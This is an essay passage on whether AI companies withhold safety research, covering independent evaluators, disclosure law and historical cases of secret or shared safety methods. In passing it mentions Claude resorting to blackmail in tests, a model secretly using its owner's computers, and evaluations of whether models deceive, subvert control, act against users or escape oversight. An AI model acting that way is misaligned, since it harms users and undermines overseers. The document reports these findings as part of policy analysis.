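*On closed-door AI safety research*, a 2025 essay on the forum LessWrong, collects answers from current and former staff. A former policy researcher at OpenAI said that getting permission to publish had become harder over several years, especially for a paper that described a problem without a solution. Another former employee said that OpenAI's now-defunct Superalignment team had mostly been free to publish. A senior Anthropic employee said in late 2023 that the company's policy was to publish safety research even if this hurt it commercially, though it did not publish everything. An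 Anthropic researcher later gave much the same account. For Google DeepMind, the essay relies on the newspaper report about its embargo.

The essay hypothesises that companies may practise "safety hoarding", which means delaying or withholding an important safety finding for commercial gain. A company might want to sell its model as safer than its rivals', avoid bad publicity or keep regulators away. Outside researchers would then waste time repeating finished work, and rivals might build more capable models without the withheld technique.

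Safety work can also go unpublished because papers take time to write and many results are too small to be worth the trouble. The essay suggests that innocent reasons like these probably account for most unpublished safety work. It also accepts that the risk of misuse can justify withholding a finding.

A reader of the essay doubted that hoarding would be profitable. A business will pay more for a model that makes fewer damaging mistakes. It has much less reason to pay for a slightly lower risk of global catastrophe, because it would share that risk with everyone else whichever company it bought from. If so, companies have a motive to hoard methods that prevent everyday failures but little commercial motive to hoard methods that prevent only catastrophes. The two kinds of failure overlap, though. A model that secretly uses its owner's computers for some other task costs its owner money and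 shows a tendency that could be very dangerous in a more capable model.

Fear of bad publicity is a more believable reason for withholding safety results. In 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude had resorted to blackmail in some of its tests, and some news coverage treated this as a fault unique to Claude. A company that publishes such results can look worse than one that never ran the tests.

The essay's evidence is thin. It comes from a handful of people, mostly anonymous, who described different companies in different years. None identified a particular method that a company had withheld to gain an advantage. Former staff may also have grievances, and current staff have reasons to be loyal. The essay states confidently that companies keep some safety research internal, but its explanation of why is much more tentative.

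### What Anthropic let METR publish

Firmer evidence appeared in the autumn of 2026, when outsiders compared what a company knew with what it made public. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it was giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. It said it could not publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of the information could help malicious people and some, such as details of computing power and training, was commercially sensitive.

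Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on its equipment and can see roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR publishes its own findings, and Anthropic cannot veto them. But Anthropic can require METR to redact information in categories Anthropic set in advance, and Anthropic also decides whether a passage belongs in one of them.

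Under earlier terms, Anthropic had more power over what an outside review could publish, but it used less of that power. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, report that the company could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers made only minor changes in response to its comments. However, they had worked from a single internal report, so they had less confidential information to reveal.

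The redactions came with deeper access. On 5 November METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to a METR passage quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR's staff had seen data on each stage of training, the computing power used, test scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. They thought AI's contribution to the research probably explained most of the acceleration.

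METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR listed the kinds of important evidence it could and could not discuss, but found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered. Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

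This is better evidence than the recollections in the essay because the company has given its own reason in writing. However, the reason is ambiguous. Helping rivals would cost Anthropic money, but Anthropic may also think it would make AI more dangerous, since its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called in September for companies to slow down. A buyout could make up for only the lost money. The redacted evidence concerned how quickly Anthropic's models were improving and why. Nothing METR published suggests that it included a safety method another company could have adopted, so the case shows a company withholding evidence about risk, which is only part of the hoarding hypothesis.

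METR read both the public and private versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, so the two can be compared. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic wrote in the public version that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from the private figures for one indicator, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

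The public wording was accurate, but readers could not have known how close the estimate was to two. The difference affected the judgement of risk. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but METR thought those models might already have crossed an early-warning threshold the company had set.

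In late November Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons business and science committee, asked Anthropic for the unredacted METR assessment. Pip White, the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) described the missing information as highly commercially sensitive and accepted that its absence "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

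In a reply also headed *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, Byrne (2026) recognised a case for keeping the material from the public but argued that Anthropic could still give it to the committee in confidence, a distinction the refusal had not made. He asked for a copy by 11 December. If the committee can keep the report secret, rivals would learn nothing from it, so the commercial argument for a second refusal would depend on the risk of a leak.

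The public therefore relies on METR much as the French deputies relied on Arago, who had examined a secret they could not see. But Arago vouched for a process that the state would publish after the vote. White's letter gives no date for publishing the redacted evidence, only an assurance that Anthropic continues to assess the trade-off.

Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, would have preferred fewer redactions but thought them worth accepting if the alternative was no assessment. He wants Congress to obtain the full version. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, objected more fundamentally to relying on private evidence. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners who work inside banks, but those examiners can check accounts against established rules. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there is no settled way to measure whether a powerful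 AI system would try to escape human control. Until there is one, evaluators have to interpret uncertain evidence, and other scientists need to see that evidence to develop better methods.

### Evaluators at OpenAI

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It had made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organisations publish their findings independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

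The assessments are limited in time and subject. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of on-site work reviewing how well OpenAI's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation. Apollo Research planned to place six people at OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to subvert the methods developers use to align and control them or their successors. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) also records its right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, a right Apollo considered essential.

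OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) judged the pilot much more restrictive. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the pilot because nobody had forced OpenAI to run it, but agreed that it fell short of Altman's promise. He thought it might still satisfy OpenAI's weaker commitment under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

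Within three weeks, Apollo used its right to discuss the limits. Its head of research, Alex Meinke, complained on social media that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026) reports that OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports Apollo's concern that it might be unable to tell whether the models can act against users or whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it.

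Outsiders cannot tell which side is right about the scope without the detailed terms, but the dispute shows why Apollo wanted the right to describe its limits. Readers can see redactions in a report, but they cannot see that records were never given to the evaluator unless the evaluator is free to mention it.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Employees may also disagree with their company about what they can tell evaluators. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. OpenAI also said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", the Associated Press reported that month in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

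The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he communicated with METR. He said talking to METR was his job. In a letter, all three said they feared OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Both accounts could be true. A researcher whose job includes talking to an evaluator could still share something the employer had not approved, and an employer could enforce a genuine rule more harshly against people who embarrass it. Judging between the accounts would require knowing what the researchers shared and what the rules allowed, and neither side's public statements establish either.

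The dismissals may affect informal exchanges between researchers as well as formal evaluations. One of the former OpenAI employees in the LessWrong essay said that breakthroughs tend to spread informally among researchers, which could help laboratories in the same area learn from each other without publishing. Staff who think a conversation could get them fired will probably say less, whatever the reason for these three dismissals.

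### The Frontier Model Forum

Companies can also share safety information with each other and nobody else. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported nonprofit founded in 2023, exists partly to help them do so. Its six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to its executive director's testimony to Congress (Meserole, 2026).

In March 2025 all the members signed an agreement on sharing information. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists what it covers.

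- Vulnerabilities are flaws in a model or its safeguards, including jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training.
- Threats are attempts by outsiders to break into a model or manipulate it.
- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping to develop biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks.

The list mostly covers dangers. A company that learned of a new jailbreak from a rival would still have to work out how to train its own model to resist it. But the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reports that members have shared "enhanced safety protocols" as well as collections of jailbreaks, so some methods have probably passed between them. The Forum says this has made its members' models safer, but outsiders cannot check that claim because the exchanges are confidential.

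Sharing is voluntary, and the group is small. xAI and the Chinese developers are not members, although their models could have the same flaws. In April 2026 three members, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, began using the Forum to share ways of detecting when Chinese developers were distilling their models, according to *Frontier Model Forum: AI Geopolitical Risk Just Got Real*, citing Bloomberg.

Fear of misuse explains why the three companies exchange jailbreaks privately, since publishing a jailbreak would help people use it. It explains their cooperation on distillation less well. Copied models may lack the original's safeguards, but the companies also have a commercial interest in stopping competitors from copying their models cheaply.

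Companies sometimes publish the safety work they do together. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran safety tests on each other's publicly available models and posted the results on their own websites, as Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025) reported. Each company risked embarrassment, but neither had to reveal how it trained its models.

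### Competition law

Companies that share information with rivals have to consider competition law. In the United States, the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts can treat an exchange of commercially sensitive information, such as future prices or production plans, as evidence of such an agreement. People who win a private antitrust lawsuit can recover three times their losses.

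Telling a rival about a jailbreak does little to limit competition, but other kinds of safety cooperation carry more legal risk. If several developers agreed to delay their next models until every model had passed a test, a customer could argue that they had conspired to keep better products off the market. Sharing training plans or release dates to arrange the delay would make the legal problem worse.

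Legal uncertainty alone can discourage cooperation, since a company's lawyers may advise against a meeting that would probably be legal. The Frontier Model Forum spent about a year with its members' experts and lawyers defining what they could share, according to *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. In a May 2026 issue brief, more than a year after the members signed the agreement, the Forum was still asking for clearer frameworks and protections for companies that share (Frontier Model Forum, 2026). Congress addressed a similar worry in 2015 by exempting exchanges of information about cyber threats from antitrust law.

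The legal risk became more concrete in September 2026, when chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement. The Associated Press reported that Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one. The US Chamber of Commerce put the question to antitrust experts for *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), and most who answered opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

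Competition law is a reasonable explanation for caution about joint pauses or private exchanges. It does not explain why a company would leave a safety method unpublished, because a developer that decides on its own to publish has made no agreement with a competitor.

### What the law requires companies to disclose

California and the European Union require some disclosure. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have the most duties, including publishing and following a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved.

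A company may redact these documents to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe each redaction and give the reason for it, as far as it can without revealing what it is protecting, and it must keep the unredacted version for five years. Readers can therefore learn that something is missing, as they can from METR's report, but the company is the first to decide what counts as a trade secret.

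SB 53 also protects employees who assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. A company may not punish them for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to deal with it. The list does not include outside evaluators, so an employee who took the same concern to METR without permission could not rely on this part of the law.

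The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers of the most capable models who sign its safety chapter agree to send regulators a detailed report on each model's risks, tests and safeguards. They publish only summaries for the public, where these are necessary to assess or reduce large-scale risks, and may remove anything that would weaken a safeguard or reveal sensitive commercial information. The AI Act also requires officials to protect the trade secrets they receive.

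The European approach is close to what Byrne asked of Anthropic, because an authority can examine information that competitors cannot. Neither system requires a company to give another developer a working safety method. In a framework, a company might explain that it trains its models to refuse certain requests, which is far less detail than Daguerre had to put in his sealed packet.

### The cryptographic weaknesses of 2026

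Late in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic withheld discoveries because publishing them would be dangerous. In a joint statement of 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that in recent months, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries.

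They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the government's post-quantum standards, which are newer forms of encryption designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies intend to move their own systems to these standards by mid-2027, as Constantin (2026) also reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*.

Anthropic's earlier conduct makes danger a believable reason for the secrecy. In July it had published other, less risky cryptographic findings in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), noting that they did not affect any systems in use. Commercial motives may still have played some part, since competitors could use details of the methods and dates to infer what the unreleased models can do.

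The secrecy also does little to stop people from protecting themselves, because an organisation can adopt the new encryption without knowing what is wrong with the old kind. But a developer cannot train its model with a safety method that another company has withheld. The case for hiding weaknesses in old encryption is therefore a poor argument for hiding ways to make AI models safer, unless the method itself would help someone cause harm.

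Outsiders have trouble judging how serious the problem is. On 2 December three federal bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), said there was no immediate and widespread threat. The same day the NSA alone described "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) notes that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two notices. The brief objects that knowledge of where the internet's cryptography fails is becoming private to two companies and the officials they consult.

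According to a summary on Digg, The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. Neither company announced a pause.

Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who won the Turing Award, argued against slowing such research that week. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (December 2026), she supported careful disclosure but warned that nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. If legitimate researchers stop, she argued, their adversaries can continue and may find the same things first. The companies cited her in their statement. Her view is nearly the opposite of what Gay-Lussac told the French peers in 1839, that others were unlikely to discover Daguerre's process.

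The two companies' experience gives her some support. Each found weaknesses without the other's help, although they did not say whether they had found the same ones. If they had, the secret could be rediscovered independently almost from the start. Their announcement may also encourage others to look, just as competitors learned from the release of o1 that its approach worked. And if open-weight models continue to trail the best closed ones by four to eight months, people outside the leading companies could have similar tools within a year or so of these discoveries. That estimate is rough, because the companies used models they had not released, and cryptographic research may need more computing power than most people can afford.

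Goldwasser's argument allows a delay in publishing the weaknesses. Even a few months of secrecy would be useful if banks, hospitals and governments replaced their encryption in that time. Any that had not would be exposed once someone else found the weaknesses, even if OpenAI and Anthropic had kept them secret.

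## Other methods kept secret or given away: forceps, furnaces, seat belts and crash data

DeepSeek took about four months to publish a working substitute for o1's secret training method. The Chamberlens, a family of doctors in London, made money by keeping their forceps for difficult births secret for about a century. Their case and three others can be compared with the daguerreotype, and the four differ in whether the method protected people and whether its owners gained by sharing it. Makers of self-driving cars now keep their crash records private, while Volvo let its rivals copy a seat belt. Victorian ironmasters also shared their furnace designs, though these saved fuel rather than protecting people.

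### The Chamberlen forceps

Obstetric forceps are a pair of curved blades that a doctor fits around a baby's head to help it out when labour has stalled. In the seventeenth century, the common method was to fasten hooks in the child's head. Peter Chamberlen the elder, whose father was a Protestant surgeon who had fled from Paris to England in 1569, probably invented the forceps. The evidence for the early years is thin, and the earliest sign of them dates from about 1630, when Chamberlen's nephew, also called Peter, seems to have had them.

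According to tradition, two people carried the forceps into the patient's house in a huge box with gilded carvings. The Chamberlens sent everyone else out of the room and blindfolded the woman. This secrecy made sense because anyone who saw the forceps could have had a pair made, while the method was even harder to work out from a delivered baby than from a finished daguerreotype.

The family tried at least twice to sell the secret. Gooch's *A Practical Compendium of Midwifery* includes a letter about a discovery at Woodham Mortimer Hall in Essex, where the younger Peter had lived. Behind a trapdoor in a closet, a later occupant found jewels, a will, two bags of instruments and a petition to the House of Commons. The petitioner lamented the deaths caused by ignorant midwives and hinted that he would disclose a safe method of delivery for money. He was proposing a buyout more than 150 years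 before the French bill of 1839. It is unknown whether he sent the petition, but Parliament did not buy the secret.

In 1670 Hugh Chamberlen, of the next generation, went to Paris to sell it. He tried to prove its worth on a patient of François Mauriceau, the leading obstetrician of the time, and failed. The woman's uterus ruptured and she died, according to Phillips in *Men-Midwives of the past*. She was very small and had rickets, which can narrow the pelvis, so this was a much harder test than most births. Daguerre, by contrast, could show buyers only his best pictures.

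Hugh left France quickly and published an English translation of Mauriceau's textbook in 1672. He had failed to sell the secret, but he used it to build up a large practice and made a fortune. Daguerre never managed to earn a good living by using his own secret. Premise 2 of the argument from precedent, that secrecy failed commercially, is therefore false for the Chamberlens.

Other practitioners, rather than a government or private buyer, made the secret public. In 1733 Edmund Chapman, a country practitioner who had taken up midwifery in about 1708, published as much as he could discover of Hugh's method. White, in *The Obstetrical Forceps* (1878), credits Chapman and another practitioner, Giffard, with making the instrument generally known. Accounts of the timing differ. Greene, in *Forceps Delivery* (1889), says the secret lasted for half a century and that the profession at large learned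 of the forceps only in about 1753. From the first evidence in 1630 to Chapman's book is 103 years.

Outsiders then improved the design, as they did with the daguerreotype. In 1747 the French obstetrician André Levret added a second curve to fit the mother's pelvis.

Phillips writes that the Chamberlens "will never be forgiven" for withholding something suffering women needed so badly. That judgement is easy to share, but the number of deaths caused by the secrecy is very hard to estimate. The claim that the forceps made births quicker and safer came from the family, which was trying to sell them, and the trial in front of Mauriceau killed the patient. Other doctors also needed a long time to learn to use them. *Transactions of the American Association of Obstetricians and Gynæcologists* reports that practitioners "greatly abused" the forceps before 1791, when Baudelocque classified the positions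 in which a baby can lie. It says the instrument could destroy life as well as save it.

In 1858, 125 years after Chapman's book, Tyler Smith told the new Obstetrical Society of London that British doctors still used forceps too little. *Forceps Delivery during the Last Fifty Years* reports his complaint that they performed craniotomy, breaking the baby's skull to remove it, twice as often as the French and four times as often as the Germans. If the Chamberlens had published in the 1630s, doctors would probably have begun slowly adopting forceps a century earlier, and many women and babies would have lived. Some others would have died at the hands of beginners, and nobody can say how many would have been saved or lost.

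### Cleveland's blast furnaces

In the Cleveland district of north-east England, ironmasters told their competitors how they had built their blast furnaces, which turn ore into iron, and how well the furnaces worked. The economist Robert Allen described the practice in the 1983 article *Collective invention*, and the title became the name for any setting in which rival firms freely release technical information and each makes small improvements to a common design.

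Between 1850 and 1875, Cleveland's furnaces became taller and the blast hotter through a long series of small increases. This reduced fuel consumption and made iron cheaper (Nuvolari, 2001, *Collective Invention during the British Industrial Revolution*). The firms devoted few resources to research. They had to build a furnace to learn what a change in design would do, because they did not understand the science well enough to predict it (P2P Foundation, *User Firms in the 18th Century Iron Industry*; despite its title, Allen's case is from the nineteenth century).

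A firm that built a taller furnace risked raising its costs. If its costs fell instead, other firms could copy the design when they next built a furnace, and perhaps make theirs a little taller. The district built enough furnaces for every firm to learn quickly, though each firm built too few to learn much from its own.

*Collective invention* (2004), a blog post summarising Allen's article, lists his reasons why competitors would help each other like this. Two explain why secrecy was not worth the trouble. The improvements were too small to patent and almost impossible to hide, because consultants and poorly paid, easily bribed workers helped to build and start each furnace.

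Allen also found several ways in which people gained by disclosing.

- Firms expected others to return the favour before they built their next furnace.
- Managers could advance their careers by publicising their work, sometimes at the expense of their employer's profits. Machine learning researchers who want to publish have a similar motive.
- Firms competed to have the largest or most productive furnace, and could not win without revealing what they had done.
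- Better furnaces made local natural resources more valuable. Cleveland was too small a part of the world industry to push down the price of iron, so the owners of those resources could only benefit.

Economists would still expect a firm to lose its advantage when it tells a rival how to cut costs. Bessen and Nuvolari (2017), in *Diffusing New Technology without Dissipating Rents*, show why this need not happen while an older technology is still in use. In their model, the extra profit on each unit made with the new technology can be written as:

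profit = *c*₀ − *c*₁ − *r*

Here *c*₀ is the running cost of the old technology, *c*₁ is the running cost of the new one, and *r* is the cost of the capital invested in it. Suppose old furnaces cost 50 shillings a ton to run, while new ones cost 35 shillings plus 5 for capital. As long as there are too few new furnaces to supply the whole market, the price stays at about 50 shillings, because at any lower price the old furnaces would shut down. The owner of a new furnace therefore makes an extra profit of 10 shillings a ton.

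If that owner finds a way to cut the running cost to 30 shillings, the profit rises to 15. It stays at 15 even if a neighbour with a new furnace learns the method, because the old furnaces still set the price. So the owner loses nothing by telling the neighbour, and may learn something useful in return. But once there are enough new furnaces to replace all the old ones, competition brings the price down to 35 shillings, which only covers costs. From then on, an owner who finds a further improvement has a reason to hide it.

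This model could explain why sharing often ends. In the three industries Bessen and Nuvolari studied (power weaving, Bessemer steel and Cornish steam engines), firms kept making good profits for a decade or more while they shared what they knew. According to the 2019 version of their article, the sharing largely stopped once the new technology had replaced the old.

AI companies also became more secretive as their products succeeded, but Bessen and Nuvolari's model does not fit them very well. When OpenAI withheld the details of GPT-4 from its rivals, language models had not replaced older ways of doing most work. In the model, a firm has little to fear from such rivals at that stage.

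### Volvo's seat belt

The three-point seat belt crosses the chest and pelvis and fastens at a low point beside the seat. Nils Bohlin, a Volvo engineer, designed it in less than a year. In 1959 the company introduced it on two models in the Nordic countries, according to a Volvo Cars press release. Bohlin applied for an American patent that August and received it on 10 July 1962, as *U.S. Patent issued for three-point seatbelt* (2016) records.

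Accounts agree that Volvo let other carmakers use the design without paying, but differ on when. Volvo Cars' *3-point safety belt from Volvo* says the company did so "immediately". Lemelson-MIT's *Nils Bohlin* places the decision in about 1963, when all Volvos had front seat belts. The discrepancy matters little for the United States, because Volvo had no patent to enforce there until July 1962.

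The American patent, granted in 1962, lasted for 17 years, so Volvo gave up the chance to charge royalties, or to keep the design for its own cars, until 1979. It is unclear how much money the royalties would have brought in. An earlier three-point belt had its straps in a Y shape instead of Bohlin's V. Volvo considers that belt less effective, but calls its own "geometrical perfection rather than a cutting-edge innovation". Other carmakers could have fitted an inferior belt if they disliked Volvo's price, which would have limited what Volvo could charge.

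The design Volvo gave away was not a secret, since the patent explained it and anyone could look at the belt in a car. The company probably also gained from giving it away, because it sells its cars partly on their safety. Volvo Group's *The three points that saved one million lives* still tells the story. The million is an estimate of all the lives the belt has saved, though, and only people who would otherwise have had a worse belt or none can be counted as saved by the free patent.

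Volvo took about four years to fit front belts in all its own cars. In 1967 Bohlin presented a study of 28,000 accidents, which reported that the belt reduced the risk of injury or death by as much as 75%. Lemelson-MIT says this report helped inspire an American rule requiring three-point belts in the front seats of new passenger cars, and persuaded several other governments to do the same. Seat belts were standard in new American cars from 1968, according to SlashGear's *Why Volvo Gave Away The Use Of Their Most Valuable Invention*. That was nine years after the first Volvo with the belt and about five years after the latest date given for the free patent.

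The legal requirement came so soon that it is uncertain how many carmakers would have adopted the belt without it. But regulators evidently did not think that a free design and good evidence were enough. Fitting belts was not enough either, because people had to wear them. Berg (2022), in *Sixty years of Volvo's seatbelt patent*, notes that governments across the world made it a legal requirement to fit belts and, later, to wear them.

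### Crash data from self-driving cars

Companies train self-driving cars partly on records of crashes and near-crashes. If they pooled these records, each could prepare its cars for dangers that only another company's cars had met. They rarely share more than the little that the law requires. In California, for example, the form for reporting a collision leaves out most of what an engineer would need to understand the crash.

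To find out why, Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *My Precious Crash Data*, interviewed twelve people who worked with such data, each at a different organisation. Half worked in the traditional car industry and half in specialised self-driving technology. The interviews were held by video in 2023 and lasted 50 to 90 minutes. Two of the researchers then labelled the ideas in the transcripts and grouped them into themes.

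All the participants agreed that sharing data would be useful. One described the waste of many companies driving around the San Francisco Bay Area to collect the same data. The participants also thought the usual objections, privacy and the huge volume of data, were manageable. Most already blurred people's faces, and their companies had ways of handling the volume. Sandhaus and colleagues suggest that privacy may even be an excuse for not sharing.

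The participants worried much more about what a competitor could learn from the data, which fell into four areas.

- **What the company considers dangerous.** One team had realised that a person lying on the ground was a good sign of a serious collision with a cyclist or motorcyclist. Its choice of data would give this idea away.
- **How it builds its system.** The way a company collects and labels data reveals a good deal about its sensors and machine learning models, including prototypes it has not released.
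- **Where its cars fail.** Engineers look for scenes that the model got wrong, add similar ones to the training data and test it again. The resulting collection is close to a list of the car's weaknesses.
- **Who might be to blame.** Records can show a driver looking at a phone, or raise questions about the company's own liability.

The second finding was that participants regarded safety knowledge as their company's private property and a competitive advantage, although they accepted that safe roads were a public good. One called data "the new gold", because the first company to develop a solution could be the first to sell it. The companies also spent heavily on the work. One had 600 to 700 people in the United States labelling data.

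Many of the companies may be wrong to believe this. One participant remarked that everybody thinks they have a unique advantage, and they cannot all be ahead. No participant reported using outside crash data to design cars, so they had little experience of what they might gain from exchanging data. The interviews are good evidence of how these employees think, but they cannot show whether a company would lose business by sharing. The sample was also small, and the researchers found the participants through their own professional contacts.

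Sandhaus and colleagues mention Volvo's belt as an example of sharing that benefited everyone. Volvo's choice was easier, however, because a belt's design reveals almost nothing about the rest of the car, while a crash record can reveal how a company trains its whole system. Anthropic gave a similar reason for its redactions to METR's report.

Some proposed remedies do not require companies to hand over data. In federated learning, each company trains a common model on its own records and shares only the improved model. Companies could also help build a shared simulator of dangerous situations, in which regulators could test every car. Aviation has gone further by standardizing incident reports and not punishing the people who make them. Airlines compete too, so competition alone does not rule out sharing safety data.

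### Comparing the cases

The table adds the daguerreotype for comparison.

| Case | Motive for secrecy or sharing | Ease of copying | How disclosure came about | Time to wide use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daguerreotype | Secrecy for profit | Hard from a picture, manageable from instructions | The French state bought it | Months to a few years where it was free, longer in England |
| Forceps | Secrecy for profit | Easy to make once seen, hard to use well | Practitioners published what they could find out | About a century to become known, and over a century more to become routine in Britain |
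| Cleveland furnaces | Sharing, for mutual benefit and because secrets leaked | Easy when building a new furnace | Firms told each other and engineering societies | Gradual, from 1850 to 1875 |
| Volvo's belt | Sharing, for safety and probably reputation | Easy | The patent described it and Volvo charged nothing | Nine years to become standard in new American cars, with a legal requirement |
| Crash data | Secrecy for competitive advantage and fear of liability | Hard to collect, easy to use only with the right tools | Mostly undisclosed, apart from brief official reports | Not yet |

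Profit is a better explanation than safety for who shared these methods and who kept them secret. The Chamberlens and the self-driving car companies withheld knowledge that could save lives, while the ironmasters gave away knowledge that saved coal. The ironmasters had little to gain from secrecy, and the Chamberlens had a great deal. Volvo is the hardest case to explain by profit, because it had a legal right to charge for its seat belt and chose not to, but it could give up the royalties and keep its reputation for safety.

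Some disclosed methods also took years to come into wide use. Doctors could read about forceps for generations before they used them well, and carmakers had a free belt design for several years before American law required belts. The ironmasters needed no law to adopt each other's improvements, because these made iron cheaper.

These cases were chosen for their differences, so they cannot show how common each outcome is. Stories of dramatic secrets and generous gifts also survive better than stories of ordinary exchange. Allen guessed that collective invention was probably the most important source of inventions under nineteenth-century conditions, and Meyer, in *Episodes of Collective Invention*, found it again among the makers of early personal computers. But Bessen and Nuvolari say most past episodes were limited in time and place. The crash-data case is unfinished, and companies may share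 much more in ten years.

Khan warns that famous cases, including Daguerre's, can mislead people who design policies for rewarding inventors, and she prefers evidence from large, representative samples. One of her own examples is Nicolas Leblanc, who found a working way to make soda from common salt after the French Academy of Sciences offered a prize for one in 1775. He never received the prize, and the revolutionary government seized his factory. An inventor who knew only Daguerre's story would have good reason to offer a secret to the French state for sale, but Leblanc's story would be a good reason to keep it.
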